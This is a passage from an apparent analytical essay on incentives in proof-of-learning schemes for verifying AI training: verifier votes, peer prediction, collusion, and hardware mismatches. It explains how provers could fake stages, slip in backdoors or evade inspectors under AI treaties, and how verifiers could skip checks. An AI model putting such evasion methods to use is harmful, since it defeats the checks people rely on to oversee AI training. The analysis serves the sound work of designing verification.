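The prover earns the reward only if the protocol accepts it at every sampled stage. The verifiers' pay depends only on their reports:

| Verifier's report | At least three verifiers gave this report | They did not |
|---|---|---|
| Normal | 0 | −2R₁ |
| F₁ or F₂ | R₁ | −2R₁ |
| Invalid (files don't match the hashes) | R₁ | −2R₁ |

If the prover is honest, all honest verifiers find the same thing at a given stage, so three of them are enough to form a quorum for the correct finding. The other two verifiers can guess or lie without changing the verdict, and they lose money whenever their reports are wrong.

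Suppose a stage costs $1 to run, a fifth of the stages are flags, and R₁ is $12. An honest verifier then earns $2.40 per stage on average, spends $1.20 on computation and keeps $1.20.

When the prover has disguised a fake stage as a flag, honest verifiers may split three to two. The protocol then pays the three in the majority and fines the other two $24 each, although all five did the same work. An honest verifier is in the majority 11 times in 16, so it receives an average of 75 cents for $2 of computation. This hardly affects a verifier's income as long as fakes are rare.

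### How many disguised fakes the vote catches

If the verifiers are honest, a fake stage that the prover lists as normal always fails. If the prover lists it as F₁, it passes when at least three of the five verifiers report F₁. Each does so with probability 1/2, which makes 32 equally likely combinations of reports. The fake fails if at most two verifiers report F₁:

κ = (C(5,0) + C(5,1) + C(5,2)) / 2⁵ = (1 + 5 + 10) / 32 = 1/2

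A single honest verifier has the same chance of contradicting the list as the five verifiers together. The five do five times the computation without catching more disguised fakes. The additional verifiers only protect against false reports.

A prover with an accomplice among the verifiers is harder to catch. The accomplice reports whatever the prover has listed, so the fake passes if two of the four honest verifiers happen to agree. The detection probability falls to

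κ = (C(4,0) + C(4,1)) / 2⁴ = 5/16

With two accomplices, the fake passes if any of the three honest verifiers agrees, so κ = 1/2³ = 1/8. Three accomplices form a quorum by themselves.

The table shows the effect on the sample size in the running example of 1,000 stages, without a penalty or competition. Theorem 6.1 then requires α to be at least 15.2/κ. The last column uses the sharper condition derived earlier.

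| Accomplices | κ | Sample size from Theorem 6.1 | Sample size from the sharper condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | 31 | 2 |
| 1 | 5/16 | 49 | 2 |
| 2 | 1/8 | 122 | 6 |
| 3 | 0 | no sample is large enough | no sample is large enough |

Each of the five verifiers has to check the whole sample of 122 stages. A check takes 1.2 runs on average, so together they do 732 stage runs, which takes almost three quarters as much compute as the training.

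The voting rule also discards the evidence in a split vote. Honest verifiers never disagree about an honestly trained stage, so a split between F₁ and F₂ means that the stage is fake or that a verifier has reported falsely. If any disagreement led to a reliable re-run with the listed seed, five honest verifiers would catch a disguised fake unless they all happened to report the listed flag, which has probability 1/32. If two of the five were accomplices, the fake would escape only if the three honest verifiers all reported the listed flag, so κ would be 7/8 instead of 1/8, and Theorem 6.1 would require 18 checks instead of 122.

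### Agreement without checking

The protocol pays verifiers for agreeing, whether or not they are right. If all five report F₁ at every stage without running anything, each earns $12 per stage, or $600 for a sample of 50. Honest checking would leave each with $60. A verifier who reports anything else falls outside the quorum and loses $24, even if its report is true. No verifier gains by changing only its own behaviour, so this is a Nash equilibrium among the verifiers.

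Reporting F₂ or "invalid" at every stage pays just as well. Reporting "normal" at every stage is also an equilibrium, although it pays nothing. In all these cases the protocol rejects almost every honest prover, because a sample of 50 stages is practically certain to include one where the prover's list differs from the verifiers' reports. Honest provers would eventually leave the network and the verifiers would lose their income, but no single verifier can prevent this by starting to check.

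Zhao and colleagues guarantee that honesty is the best choice only when at most two of the five verifiers collude and the rest are honest. Under that assumption, a verifier who always reports F₁ is right at one stage in ten and loses $24 at the others, for an average loss of $20.40 per stage. Sealed reports also keep a lazy verifier from waiting to see what the others report.

This protects an honest group against one or two lazy members, but it doesn't rule out the other equilibria. Verifiers can all report F₁ without seeing one another's reports or secretly agreeing to do so, as long as each expects the others to report it. That expectation could arise because most of them run the same software with the same default answer. It is harder for a group that already checks honestly to switch to reporting F₁, since at least three of the five have to switch at once before any of them profits.

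One operator could do this alone by holding three of the five places under different names. Verifiers join freely until the places are full, so an operator who watches for new tasks may be able to take three before anyone else arrives. Drawing the five verifiers at random from a large pool would make this harder. An operator who controlled a tenth of the pool would hold a majority in about one task in 117, rising to about one in 17 with a fifth of the pool and one in five with a third. In those tasks the operator could approve any fake run or reject any honest one.

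### A reward for worthless files

The payment for "invalid" creates a problem even if only one verifier is dishonest. Zhao and colleagues describe R₁ as a reward for flags, but in their reward table verifiers also earn it when a quorum agrees that the prover's files don't match the published hashes, which takes almost no computation to check.

A prover could therefore publish random hashes without training anything and hand over files that don't match them. All five verifiers would honestly report "invalid" at all 50 stages and earn $600 each. If the scheme has no penalty for cheating, the prover would lose nothing, and a prover who was also one of the verifiers would make $600 from each worthless run.

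A penalty of more than $600, or 30 per cent of the $2,000 reward in the running example, would remove the profit from one place. Someone who held all five places would still profit unless the penalty exceeded $3,000. Paying nothing for "invalid", as for "normal", would be simpler. Verifiers would still report "invalid" truthfully if they expected the others to do so, because any other report would cost them $24.

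### Peer prediction

Zhao and colleagues study the verifiers' payments more generally in *It Takes Two*. They use peer prediction, which pays people for their reports according to how these relate to other people's reports, when nobody can look up the truth. A verifier who finds an F₁ flag has more reason to expect the others to report F₁. With suitable payments, the verifier does best by reporting the finding truthfully.

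The design starts with two verifiers. Their expectations form a belief matrix B, in which B_xy is the probability that the other verifier finds y, given that this one has found x. The designer has to choose a matrix of payments T, in which T_zy is the payment for reporting z when the other verifier reports y. If the other verifier is honest, a verifier who finds x and reports z can expect

W_xz = Σ_y B_xy × T_zy

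Let c(x) be the cost of a check that ends in finding x, and let δ be a safety margin. The payments have to satisfy three conditions:

- A truthful report earns at least δ more than the check cost: W_xx ≥ c(x) + δ.
- A false report after a check leaves the verifier at least δ out of pocket: W_xz ≤ c(x) − δ for every z other than x.
- A report without a check has an expected payment of −δ or less, whatever the verifier reports.

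All three conditions are linear in the unknown payments, so a computer can solve them by linear programming. Zhao and colleagues prove that a solution exists for any margin if B is invertible and an honest stage never looks dishonest. Invertibility means that no row of B is a weighted combination of the others, so each finding leads to different expectations. The designer can then choose the values of W and calculate the payments from them.

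The matrix B assumes that no prover cheats, and the margin δ makes up for the small error in that assumption. Assuming this avoids a problem with many earlier peer-prediction schemes, whose payments depend on the logarithms of probabilities and grow without limit as cheating becomes rarer. When there are more than two verifiers, the scheme scores each one against every other and pays it the average score.

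### A worked example

An appendix to *It Takes Two* applies the method to a single stage of a training run. In its example, half of all stages are flags, split evenly between two kinds. Each verifier checks a random half of the stages and reports the rest as normal, so it misses half of the flags. A verifier who finds F₁ therefore expects the other verifier to report F₁ or "normal" with equal probability. A verifier who finds nothing unusual expects the other to report "normal" with probability 5/6 and each kind of flag with probability 1/12.

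With a stage cost of 1 and a margin of 0.2, the linear program produces these payments:

| Own report | Other reports normal | Other reports F₁ | Other reports F₂ | Other reports dishonest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 2.10 | −7.16 | −7.16 | −1.08 |
| F₁ | −1.54 | 6.47 | −4.46 | −1.24 |
| F₂ | −1.54 | −4.46 | 6.47 | −1.24 |
| Dishonest | −2.20 | 5.80 | 5.80 | 7.40 |

A verifier who finds F₁ has spent 2 on the check. If it reports the finding truthfully, its expected payoff is half of 6.47 minus half of 1.54, or 2.47, which leaves a gain of 0.47 after subtracting the cost of the check. If it reports "normal", it loses 4.53 on average. A verifier who always reports "normal" without checking loses 0.22 per stage, while an honest one gains 0.28. In the calculations, honest checking remained profitable and every alternative unprofitable as long as fewer than 4.5 per cent of stages were dishonest.

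The margin also gives some protection against colluding or malicious verifiers. If N is the largest payment or fine and there are n verifiers, one false reporter can change an honest verifier's expected pay by at most 2N/(n − 1). The margin therefore covers up to

δ(n − 1) / (2N)

false reporters. Large payments give each false reporter more influence, so the linear program looks for the smallest N that satisfies the conditions. In the example N is 7.4, and the guarantee covers a single false reporter only if there are at least 75 verifiers. This is a worst-case bound, and a larger margin would improve it up to a point, but for a group of five it promises nothing.

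The method determines only what verifiers earn. Zhao and colleagues leave the rule for accepting or rejecting the prover to future work.

### Why reports alone are not enough

The example also has equilibria in which neither verifier checks. If both always report "normal", each earns 2.10 per stage. Each earns 6.47 if both always report the same kind of flag, and 7.40 if both always report "dishonest", which is 26 times what an honest verifier gains. In each case, a verifier earns less if it changes its report while the other does not.

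Any scheme whose payments depend only on the verifiers' reports has an equilibrium in which nobody checks. If the other verifiers choose their reports without looking at the stage, running it doesn't help a verifier predict what they will say, so checking costs money and brings no benefit. Each verifier then only has to choose what to report, and Nash's theorem guarantees that a game with a finite number of options has at least one equilibrium, possibly a mixed one. This remains an equilibrium when verifiers are allowed to check, because nobody gains by starting to.

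A designer can still make these equilibria less attractive. The scheme could pay verifiers a bonus when their reports on the same stage agree, and deduct the bonus multiplied by the rate at which their reports on different stages agree. Verifiers who always report F₁ would earn nothing, because they agree just as often at different stages as at the same stage. If a fifth of the stages are flags, honest verifiers always agree at the same stage but only 66 per cent of the time at different stages, so each would earn 34 per cent of the bonus. A bonus of more than $3.53 would cover the average cost of $1.20 per check. But verifiers could get around this too, by agreeing on a public formula that turns stage numbers into a varied list of reports.

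### Sharing one check

Verifiers can also save money by having one of them run the check and share the result. Properly sealing the reports prevents a verifier from copying a report against its author's will, but the author may share it willingly. If five verifiers split the cost of one check under the voting scheme, each keeps $2.16 per stage instead of $1.20. The verifier who runs the stage has no reason to mislead the others, because its own report would then be outside the quorum.

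The collusion guarantee in *It Takes Two* doesn't cover colluders who pool their findings. It assumes that colluders coordinate their reports but that each still forms expectations from its own finding alone. Zhao and colleagues prove that when the pairwise payments favour agreement, colluders who pool their findings can always do at least as well by all reporting the same thing. They consider this fairly harmless because at least one member of the group still checks.

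The arithmetic of the vote still works when some reports are disguised fakes. Three verifiers who copy one honest report match the prover's list half the time, so κ is still 1/2. But the network pays for five checks and may get only one. If the verifier who does the work is the prover's accomplice, the others repeat a false report in good faith, and the accomplice controls the quorum.

### Re-running only the disputed stages

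In SEDULity, Cao and colleagues have each verifier draw its own sample of stages to check. The other verifiers re-run only the disputed stages, which shows directly whether the prover or the disputing verifier was right.

The same amount of checking then covers more of the run. If five verifiers check 50 stages each, they all check the same 50 under Zhao and colleagues' protocol, but can cover up to 250 different stages under SEDULity. Suppose a prover fakes 10 of 1,000 stages and lists them all as flags. If the verifiers are honest, Zhao and colleagues' vote catches this prover about 22 per cent of the time, compared with about 71 per cent for SEDULity's separate samples.

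It is less clear why the other verifiers would do the re-run. In Cao and colleagues' basic design, each verifier receives a reward to compensate for its checking, whatever the verdict on the prover. A fixed reward can cover an occasional extra run, but the verifier's dilemma recurs in disputes because a verifier earns the same if it skips the run and takes a side. If careless verifiers cause nine in ten disputes, a verifier that always sides with the prover without looking will be right nine times in ten.

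A fine on the losing side could pay for the re-run. In the voting example, the $24 fine for a wrong report would cover re-runs by four other verifiers at $1 each. The fine would also discourage verifiers from raising false disputes to create paid work for their friends. But the verifiers who do the re-runs decide who loses, so the scheme still depends on their honesty.

*VeriLLM* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2025) applies a rule of this kind to inference. If a committee rejects a server's answer, the server can appeal to a larger committee. If the larger committee overturns the verdict, those who voted to reject lose their deposits, and if it upholds the verdict, the server pays for the additional round. Only a wrongly rejected server has reason to appeal, because a dishonest one expects to lose. A verifier can process a finished answer in one pass, using about 1 per cent of the computation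 needed to produce it, whereas re-running a training stage takes as much computation as the original run.

Wang and colleagues also take precautions against copying. Each verifier has to commit to numbers from its own computation before it sees the server's, and it adds fresh randomness to its sealed verdict. However, verifiers who reject an answer can earn a reward if their numbers match, so a committee could agree to submit the same invented numbers. The appeal is supposed to deter this. Wang and colleagues conclude that the possibility of an appeal makes honest voting the only equilibrium, but they assume that most verifiers in the whole network are honest. An appeal can correct a committee that happens to have a dishonest majority, but it can't help if most of the network already follows the same dishonest convention.

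An auditor whom everyone trusted could break such a convention cheaply. In the voting example, the auditor would re-run one random stage per task with the listed seed, at a cost of $1, and fine any verifier whose report was wrong. Verifiers who always reported F₁ would be wrong 90 per cent of the time, so a fine of just over $600 would make honest checking more profitable. But Zhao and colleagues designed the vote for networks without such an auditor.

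## What the argument assumes about the prover

The voting scheme rewards careful checking only if its assumptions about provers hold. Zhao and colleagues assume that few provers cheat, that provers place their flags at random and keep them secret, that they want only the reward, and that faking one stage doesn't change the cost of training the others.

### Cheating must already be rare

Honest verifiers may disagree about a fake stage, which exposes them to fines. According to Zhao and colleagues' Theorem 6.6, the flag rewards still outweigh this risk, and honest checking is a verifier's best choice, if at most two of the five verifiers collude and the cheating rate does not exceed a certain bound.

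In the running example, with a fifth of the stages flagged and a flag reward R₁ of $12, an honest verifier keeps $1.20 per stage on average if the prover is honest. If the prover cheats, the payment rule can at worst fine the verifier 2R₁, or $24. When a share ε of provers cheat, the verifier can therefore expect at least

(1 − ε) × $1.20 − ε × $24

which is positive as long as ε is below 4.8 per cent.

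For the general case, let c be the cost of a stage divided by R₁. Checking takes 1 + η runs per stage on average, where η is the flag rate, so with an honest prover the verifier keeps A × R₁, where

A = η − (1 + η)c

The expected income is positive if (1 − ε)A − 2ε > 0, or ε < A/(A + 2). Since A is less than 1, A/3 is always below this limit, and Zhao and colleagues use it as a simpler guarantee:

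ε = [η − (1 + η)c] / 3

In the example this is 3.3 per cent. The paper's printed formula uses the lower checking cost of 1 + η/2 and gives 3.6 per cent. The calculation leaves out the up to $2 that the verifier spends on computation at each fake stage, but A/3 is low enough to cover that as well. A separate condition ensures that a verifier can't profit by reporting without checking. In the example it holds until 29 per cent of provers cheat, so it doesn't affect the result.

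The next table shows how the tolerated rate depends on the flag rate and the reward.

| Flag rate | Flag reward | Average pay per stage | Average cost per stage | Tolerated cheating rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | $6 | $1.20 | $1.20 | 0 |
| 0.2 | $12 | $2.40 | $1.20 | 3.3% |
| 0.2 | $24 | $4.80 | $1.20 | 5.0% |
| 0.4 | $12 | $4.80 | $1.40 | 9.4% |

Doubling either the reward or the number of flags raises a verifier's pay to $4.80, but doubling the flags increases tolerance much more. A larger reward also raises the fine, which is always twice the reward. At a flag rate of 0.2, no reward can raise the guaranteed rate above 6.7 per cent.

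These figures are cautious because the theorem allows for two dishonest verifiers in the group. If the other four verifiers are honest, an honest verifier loses an average of only $1.25 at a fake stage, including the cost of computation, and honest checking would stay profitable until nearly half of all stages were fake.

*It Takes Two*, by Zhao and colleagues, requires only that an upper limit on the cheating rate be known. The paper proves that a wrong belief about the other verifiers' findings does no more damage than a corresponding share of malicious verifiers, so the same safety margin has to cover both. Its general guarantee is very weak in practice. For the payments in the paper's worked example, the guarantee covers cheating rates up to about 0.08 per cent, whereas a direct calculation for the same payments showed that honest checking is worthwhile at rates up to 4.5 per cent.

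### Honest provers and honest verifiers depend on each other

The argument now goes in a circle. Provers are honest because verifiers check, and verifiers check because nearly all provers are honest.

The proof that honesty is an equilibrium holds despite this, since an equilibrium only has to sustain itself. Drivers in a country keep to the left because everyone else does, and that makes the custom stable. But its stability doesn't explain how the country came to adopt it, just as Theorem 6.6 doesn't explain how a network with many cheats would become honest.

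If 30 per cent of provers cheat when a network opens, the theorem no longer guarantees that checking is profitable. With flags, cheating makes checking less profitable, because every fake stage turns an honest verifier's average gain of $1.20 into a loss of $1.25, or more if some of the other verifiers are dishonest. If enough verifiers stopped checking as a result, cheating would become safer and more provers would cheat. A bounty scheme would tend to correct itself, because cheating would make checking more profitable.

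Whether this would happen depends on how quickly each side responds to its losses. Zhao and colleagues prove that the honest equilibrium exists but don't model how behaviour changes over time. A network could avoid this problem by starting with trusted verifiers, who don't need flags, and replacing them with paid strangers once cheating had become rare. But the network would need a trusted party at the start, which a decentralised network is meant to avoid.

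Some provers may also cheat for reasons that the payments don't affect. If such provers make up more than 3.3 per cent of the total, the guarantee never applies, even if all the others are honest.

### The prover has no reason to keep the flags secret

The prover is supposed to hide its list of flags until the verifiers have committed to their reports. But its pay depends only on whether the run passes, so it earns nothing for hiding the flags well.

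A verifier who knows the list can copy it instead of running anything. For a sample of 50 stages, it would still earn about $120 in flag rewards but save the $60 that honest checking costs, so it would pay up to $60 for the list. Selling the list to five verifiers could therefore add up to $300 to an honest prover's $1,000 profit. The prover's published hash of the list makes the sale easier, because the buyer can use it to confirm that the list is genuine.

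A single buyer risks a fine, because if the prover has faked a stage and listed it as normal, the four honest verifiers will report flags there. With three buyers this risk disappears, since their copied reports form a quorum at every stage. The prover could then fake the whole run, and would be willing to give the list away for free.

Theorem 6.6 allows up to two verifiers to collude with each other but assumes that the prover isn't part of the group, so it doesn't cover this case. Cao and colleagues explain that a prover in SEDULITY will reveal its list after the check because the run fails otherwise, but they don't give a reason for the prover to keep the list secret until then.

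The flags also have to be unpredictable. A prover loses nothing by making every fifth stage a flag and alternating between the two kinds, or by using software that always generates the same list. Verifiers who noticed the pattern could fill in their reports without contacting the prover.

In *It Takes Two*, the system rather than the prover inserts the flags, at a fixed rate. Truebit's method of choosing forced errors shows how a network could do this without a trusted official. Applied to training, it would make the flags unpredictable. It would also stop provers from training a stage with all three seeds and keeping whichever result suits them best, which the original protocol allows as long as the list ends up with the right number of flags.

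But it would not keep the flags secret, because whoever trains a stage has to know which seed to use. The prover therefore always knows the list, no matter who drew it up. One remedy would be to pay part of the prover's deposit to anyone who publishes the list too early. Selling the list would then be risky for the prover, because a buyer could publish it and collect the money. But this needs a deposit, and Zhao and colleagues would prefer a scheme without one. It also wouldn't stop a prover who runs some of the verifiers under other names from giving them the list.

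### Provers with other motives

Incentive security assumes that the prover wants the reward. A prover who wants to plant a backdoor or ruin a competitor's model may be willing to lose the reward. Zhao and colleagues mention an intern at ByteDance who sabotaged the training of a language model, after which the company reportedly sought $1.1 million in damages.

Proposition D.1 limits how much of a training run a prover can corrupt with disguised fakes without being caught, but the limit is loose. A verifier who checks 50 of 1,000 stages has a 5 per cent chance of checking any particular stage, and detects a disguised fake in only half of those checks. A single corrupted stage therefore has a 97.5 per cent chance of escaping detection.

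The table extends the calculation to more stages. Its last column shows how much a successful attack must be worth to the prover to make up for the risk of losing the $2,000 reward, if there is no penalty and corrupting a stage takes as much computation as training it.

| Corrupted stages | Chance of escaping | Outside benefit that makes it worthwhile |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 97.5% | $51 |
| 10 | 78% | $570 |
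| 50 | 28% | $5,100 |
| 100 | 8% | $24,000 |
| 184 | 0.8% | $247,000 |

The chance of escape falls to 1 per cent at 176 corrupted stages, close to the proposition's bound of about 184. The prover can therefore tamper with more than a tenth of the run and still have a realistic chance of escaping.

Penalties don't help much when the prover needs to fake only one stage. To deter an attack worth $1 million, the reward and the penalty would together have to exceed $39 million. Checking more stages doesn't solve the problem either, because a verifier who follows the flag protocol at all 1,000 stages still misses a single disguised fake half the time, unless someone re-runs the stage with the seed on the prover's list.

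Zhao and colleagues reply that a few bad stages may not matter if each can change the model only slightly. They suggest using anomaly detection to find stages that changed the weights more than normal training would, and checking those first. This brings back Jia and colleagues' rule of re-running the largest updates, in addition to the random sample.

The verifier would need to know the size of every update, but it receives only the weights of the sampled stages. The prover would therefore publish a compressed version of each checkpoint, made with a random projection that turns millions of weights into a much shorter list of numbers while approximately preserving the distances between checkpoints. The length of the list depends on the number of checkpoints and the accuracy required, not on the size of the model. The hash of the full training record determines the projection, so the prover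 can't know the projection during training and use it to make its updates look small.

The prover could still hide a large jump with a false projection. But if the jump had a lasting effect on the weights, the prover would also have to falsify the projections of many later checkpoints, and the verifier could compare these with the real weights at every stage it sampled.

Attacks that don't need a large jump are harder to deal with. Su and colleagues' attack on chosen targets barely changed the model's overall scores, which suggests that the size of an update is a poor measure of the harm it does. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments a stage was a whole epoch, which gives an attacker a full pass through the data. They only outline anomaly detection and leave its implementation and analysis to future work, so nobody knows yet how much damage a careful attacker could do while staying within its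 limits.

### When one fake stage makes the rest free

The prover's payoff formula assumes that faking a stage costs nothing and doesn't change the cost of later stages. Cao and colleagues make the same assumption about cost, and also assume that a fake stage takes no time.

Assuming that fakes take no work to produce is cautious. In one of Zhao and colleagues' experiments, producing an entirely fake run still took 170 seconds, about 6 per cent of the time needed for an honest one.

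The assumption about later stages is riskier, because a fake stage can reduce the computation they need. Many neural networks use units that output zero whenever their input is negative. A prover could fake the first stage by saving weights that make every unit in the last hidden layer output zero, whatever picture the network receives. The weights up to that point then have no effect on the loss, so gradient descent leaves them unchanged. Only a few constants in the output layer still change, and the prover can calculate these from the labels without running the network.

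The other 999 stages now cost almost nothing. They also pass every check, because each checkpoint follows from the previous one by the agreed procedure. By Zhao and colleagues' definition, the run is 99.9 per cent honest. If the prover lists the first stage as a flag, it gets through 50 checks 97.5 per cent of the time and earns $1,950 on average, almost twice the $1,000 an honest prover makes. Even if the verifier checked all 1,000 stages, the cheating prover would earn as much on average as an honest one. If every check of a fake stage exposed it, the verifier would still have to check more than 500 stages to make cheating less profitable than honesty.

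The resulting model gives the same answer to every picture, so a quick accuracy test would expose it. The compressed checkpoints would also expose it, because they would show that the model hardly changed after the first stage. The basic scheme includes neither the test nor the checkpoints. A low minimum accuracy, set only to catch useless models, would avoid most of the difficulty that Zhao and colleagues see in accuracy targets.

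### When the prover is a frontier developer

A company or government that trains a leading AI model under a law or treaty has much more at stake than a fee. It may gain a military or commercial advantage by breaking the rules, and no one can set a reward and deposit large enough to outweigh that advantage. In that case, the table above matters more than the theorems about payoffs. If a violation takes up 1 per cent of a run of 1,000 stages, inspectors whose checks never fail need to re-run about 260 stages for a 95 per cent chance of finding it.

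Recent proposals for verifying such rules combine re-running with other evidence. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways of checking how states use thousands of AI chips over several months. In one of them, physically secured computers re-run parts of the declared work to see whether the results match. Sensors such as power meters measure how much computation the data centre did in total, and inspectors compare this with the declared amount. Without this comparison, a developer could submit a flawless record of one run while training another model in secret.

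A developer could write a violation into the declared procedure, for instance by hiding it in the training data. Every stage would then match when re-run, so the re-run would not expose the violation. Baker and colleagues list detecting code and data designed to fool a partial re-run as an unsolved problem.

Confidentiality is another obstacle. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) proposes repeating declared work in a data centre that both sides trust, ideally revealing only whether the results match. Even this may be hard to arrange, because the details of the work could be as sensitive as the location of nuclear weapons. Baker and colleagues suggest using small clusters, which would be slow. Suppose a run uses 10,000 chips for 90 days and has 1,000 stages. If speed is proportional to the number of chips, a cluster of 100 would take nine days to repeat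 one stage and 450 days to repeat 50. Dividing the run into 100,000 stages would cut the time to repeat 50 of them to four and a half days, with the same chance of catching a violation that takes up a given share of the run, but the developer would have to store 100,000 checkpoints.

A shared data centre would make the verifier's dilemma easier to solve. If both sides can watch the machines, an inspector can't secretly skip a re-run, so there is less need for flags.

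Inspectors have other reasons to look carefully. Those sent by a rival state want to find violations, and may be more tempted to make false accusations than to do nothing. Auditors hired by a national regulator, or the permanent staff of an international agency, are closer to the verifiers in Zhao and colleagues' model. They may check honest runs for years without finding anything.

The incentives in these proposals are mostly for people who work for the developer. Baker and colleagues want programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers, and *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) recommends strong incentives for them where possible. Because AI research needs relatively few chips and is hard to detect from outside, the paper also suggests that inspectors interview staff, as the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) cites the mathematical literature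 by Rudolf Avenhaus and others on inspections. That literature usually treats the inspecting body as a single player, so it doesn't address whether the body's employees have reason to be thorough.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) says on-site inspection is possible today but is labour-intensive and can't provide continuous monitoring. The more inspectors a treaty needs, the harder it is to supervise each one, so planted answers could still be useful. A regulator could require a developer to train some stages with alternative seeds and test whether the inspectors identify them.

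Keeping the flags secret would then be a bigger problem than in a commercial network. An honest prover who leaks the list does it for a little extra money. A developer that is breaking the rules knows where every flag is and has much more to gain from auditors who don't check.

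## When an honest re-run does not match exactly

A verifier can tell an honest stage from a fake one, or a normal stage from a flag, only if an honest re-run reproduces the prover's weights. On real hardware, it often fails to reproduce them, even when both parties follow the agreed procedure with the same data and seed.

### Why two machines get different numbers

Computers do most training arithmetic with floating-point numbers, which have a fixed number of significant digits, and round nearly every result to fit. The order of additions can therefore change the sum. With three significant digits, 100 + 0.4 gives 100, and adding another 0.4 gives 100 again. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.8, and 100 + 0.8 rounds to 101.

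Each step of training a neural network involves adding long lists of numbers. A graphics chip (GPU) splits each sum among many parallel units and combines the parts in a pattern that depends on the chip, and often on how many chips share the work. Some programs let the units add their parts in whatever order they finish, so even the same machine can give different results on two runs.

*OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) lists further causes of mismatches. One chip may compute a × b + c in a single operation and round once, while another rounds after the multiplication and again after the addition. Apple's GPUs treat numbers extremely close to zero as zero, but NVIDIA's keep them by default. Different kinds of processor also turn the same seed into different random sequences, unless the software overrides their built-in generators.

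These differences start in the last digits but can grow, because each step of training begins with the result of the one before. In *CertiSum*, Rhyner, Gao and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter language model for 200 steps on AMD and NVIDIA chips separately, from the same starting state and on the same data. With the manufacturers' own matrix routines, the losses already differed at the first step. On educational web text, the median difference was 0.75 per cent and the largest was 13 per cent. On source code, the figures were 1.2 and 20 per cent. The chips were using 4-bit numbers, which save memory and time but make training more sensitive to how the work is divided.

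### Tolerances and their weakness

Jia and colleagues' original proof-of-learning scheme allowed for such differences by having the verifier accept a stage if the re-run's weights came within a set distance of the recorded ones. To avoid rejecting honest provers, this distance had to exceed the largest difference that hardware might cause in an honest re-run at any point in training. As a result, the verifier could also accept records that no honest training had produced.

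Zhao and colleagues cite two papers whose attacks exploited this leeway: *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning* (2022) by Rui Zhang and co-authors, and *Proof-of-Learning is Currently More Broken Than You Think* (2023) by Congyu Fang and co-authors.

*Are adversarial examples against proof-of-learning adversarial?*, by Fang, Jia and colleagues, replied to the 2022 attack paper. Three of the four had helped devise the original scheme. They agreed that a fixed tolerance was a weakness but thought they could repair it. Honest re-runs in the attack paper differed by only about a tenth as much as in their own experiments, and they could match that result only by training and checking on the same machine. They concluded that the attack assumed access to the verifier's hardware. They also found that the attack failed on one image dataset when the verifier required a checkpoint every 10 steps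 instead of every 100. They advised provers to publish a hash of the training data rather than the data itself. All four later co-wrote the 2023 paper, so the reply does not give their final view of the scheme's security.

Chang, Jiang and colleagues, in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification* (2025), attribute such failures to acceptance rules based on intuition. They instead derive a rule from a formal model of possible attacks, and their scheme withstood the attacks that had broken earlier schemes. However, it is meant to settle who owns a model, not whether somebody has earned a fee for training it.

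A tolerance can be much tighter if it covers a single operation rather than a whole stage. *TAO* sets a separate tolerance for each type of operation, using both theoretical and measured limits on rounding errors. A dispute narrows to one operation, so rounding errors can't build up before the comparison, and the chips can run their usual software at full speed. A verifier in the flag scheme, by contrast, compares weights only after running a whole stage.

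### What the two training schemes propose

Zhao and colleagues prescribe the seed, which removes the deliberate randomness from training. In a footnote, they suggest handling the remaining rounding differences with high precision and a tolerance too small for any meaningful attack. Cao and colleagues, also in a footnote, propose that miners use the same software versions or agree on the most significant digits. They then assume that re-runs match. Neither group tests its proposal on different types of hardware.

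Using the same software does not guarantee that an honest re-run will match exactly. *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism* reports that training on three types of NVIDIA GPU produced different models, even with the same software version, the same seed and the software's deterministic settings.

Comparing only the leading digits fails when two nearly equal results lie on opposite sides of a rounding boundary. Rounded to one decimal place, 0.2499 becomes 0.2 and 0.2501 becomes 0.3. If each weight independently had a one-in-a-million chance of this happening, two copies of a model with 10 million weights would match completely only about one time in 22,000.

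Such differences are a serious problem for SEDULity, because miners who re-run a block-producing stage accept the block only if their weights have the same hash as the prover's. If AMD and NVIDIA chips gave different hashes, miners with different chips would disagree about which blocks were valid, and the ledger could split.

High precision reduces rounding differences but makes training more expensive, and the industry is moving towards lower precision. According to Rhyner and colleagues, going from 8-bit to 4-bit numbers halves memory use and at least doubles the speed of matrix calculations. In the flag scheme, the tolerance must also be smaller than the difference between the results of training a stage with the normal seed and with an alternative one, or verifiers would mistake flags for normal stages.

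### What a false mismatch costs a verifier

In the running example, a stage costs $1, a fifth of the stages are flags, the flag reward R₁ is $12, and an honest verifier gains $1.20 per stage. Suppose a re-run with the correct seed fails to match with probability q, independently for each verifier.

At a normal stage, the verifier takes the mismatch for a flag, spends another $1 on an alternative seed, and reports a flag. The other verifiers report "normal", so it pays the fine of 2R₁ ($24), which brings the total cost of the mismatch to $25.

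At a flag, a mismatch matters only if the verifier happens to try the right alternative, which it does half the time. It then reports the wrong kind of flag and pays $24 instead of earning $12. The average gain per stage is therefore

$1.20 − q × (0.8 × $25 + 0.2 × ½ × $36) = $1.20 − q × $23.60

which falls to zero at a mismatch rate of 5.1 per cent. Above this rate honest verifiers lose money. Guessing would cost them even more, so they would leave the network rather than become lazy. A higher reward helps only up to a point because the fine rises with it. Doubling R₁ raises the break-even rate to 7.8 per cent, and no reward can raise it above 10.5 per cent.

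Mismatches hurt honest provers too. The next table compares the basic protocol, which rejects a run after a single failed check, with the five-verifier vote. It assumes 50 checked stages.

| Mismatch rate | Verifier's gain per stage | Honest runs rejected by one verifier | Honest runs rejected by the vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | $1.20 | 0 | 0 |
| 1% | $0.96 | 39% | 0.04% |
| 3% | $0.49 | 78% | 1.1% |
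| 5% | $0.02 | 92% | 4.7% |

The vote protects provers well against independent mismatches, but not against mismatches that all the verifiers share. If the prover's chips round differently from those of all five verifiers, no seed produces a match at any stage. The verifiers then report flags at random, and the prover fails at the first normal stage in the sample. Each verifier loses an average of $1.25 per stage, just as it would if the stage were fake. The 3.3 per cent of cheating provers that Theorem 6.6 allows for in the example must now also include honest provers with incompatible hardware.

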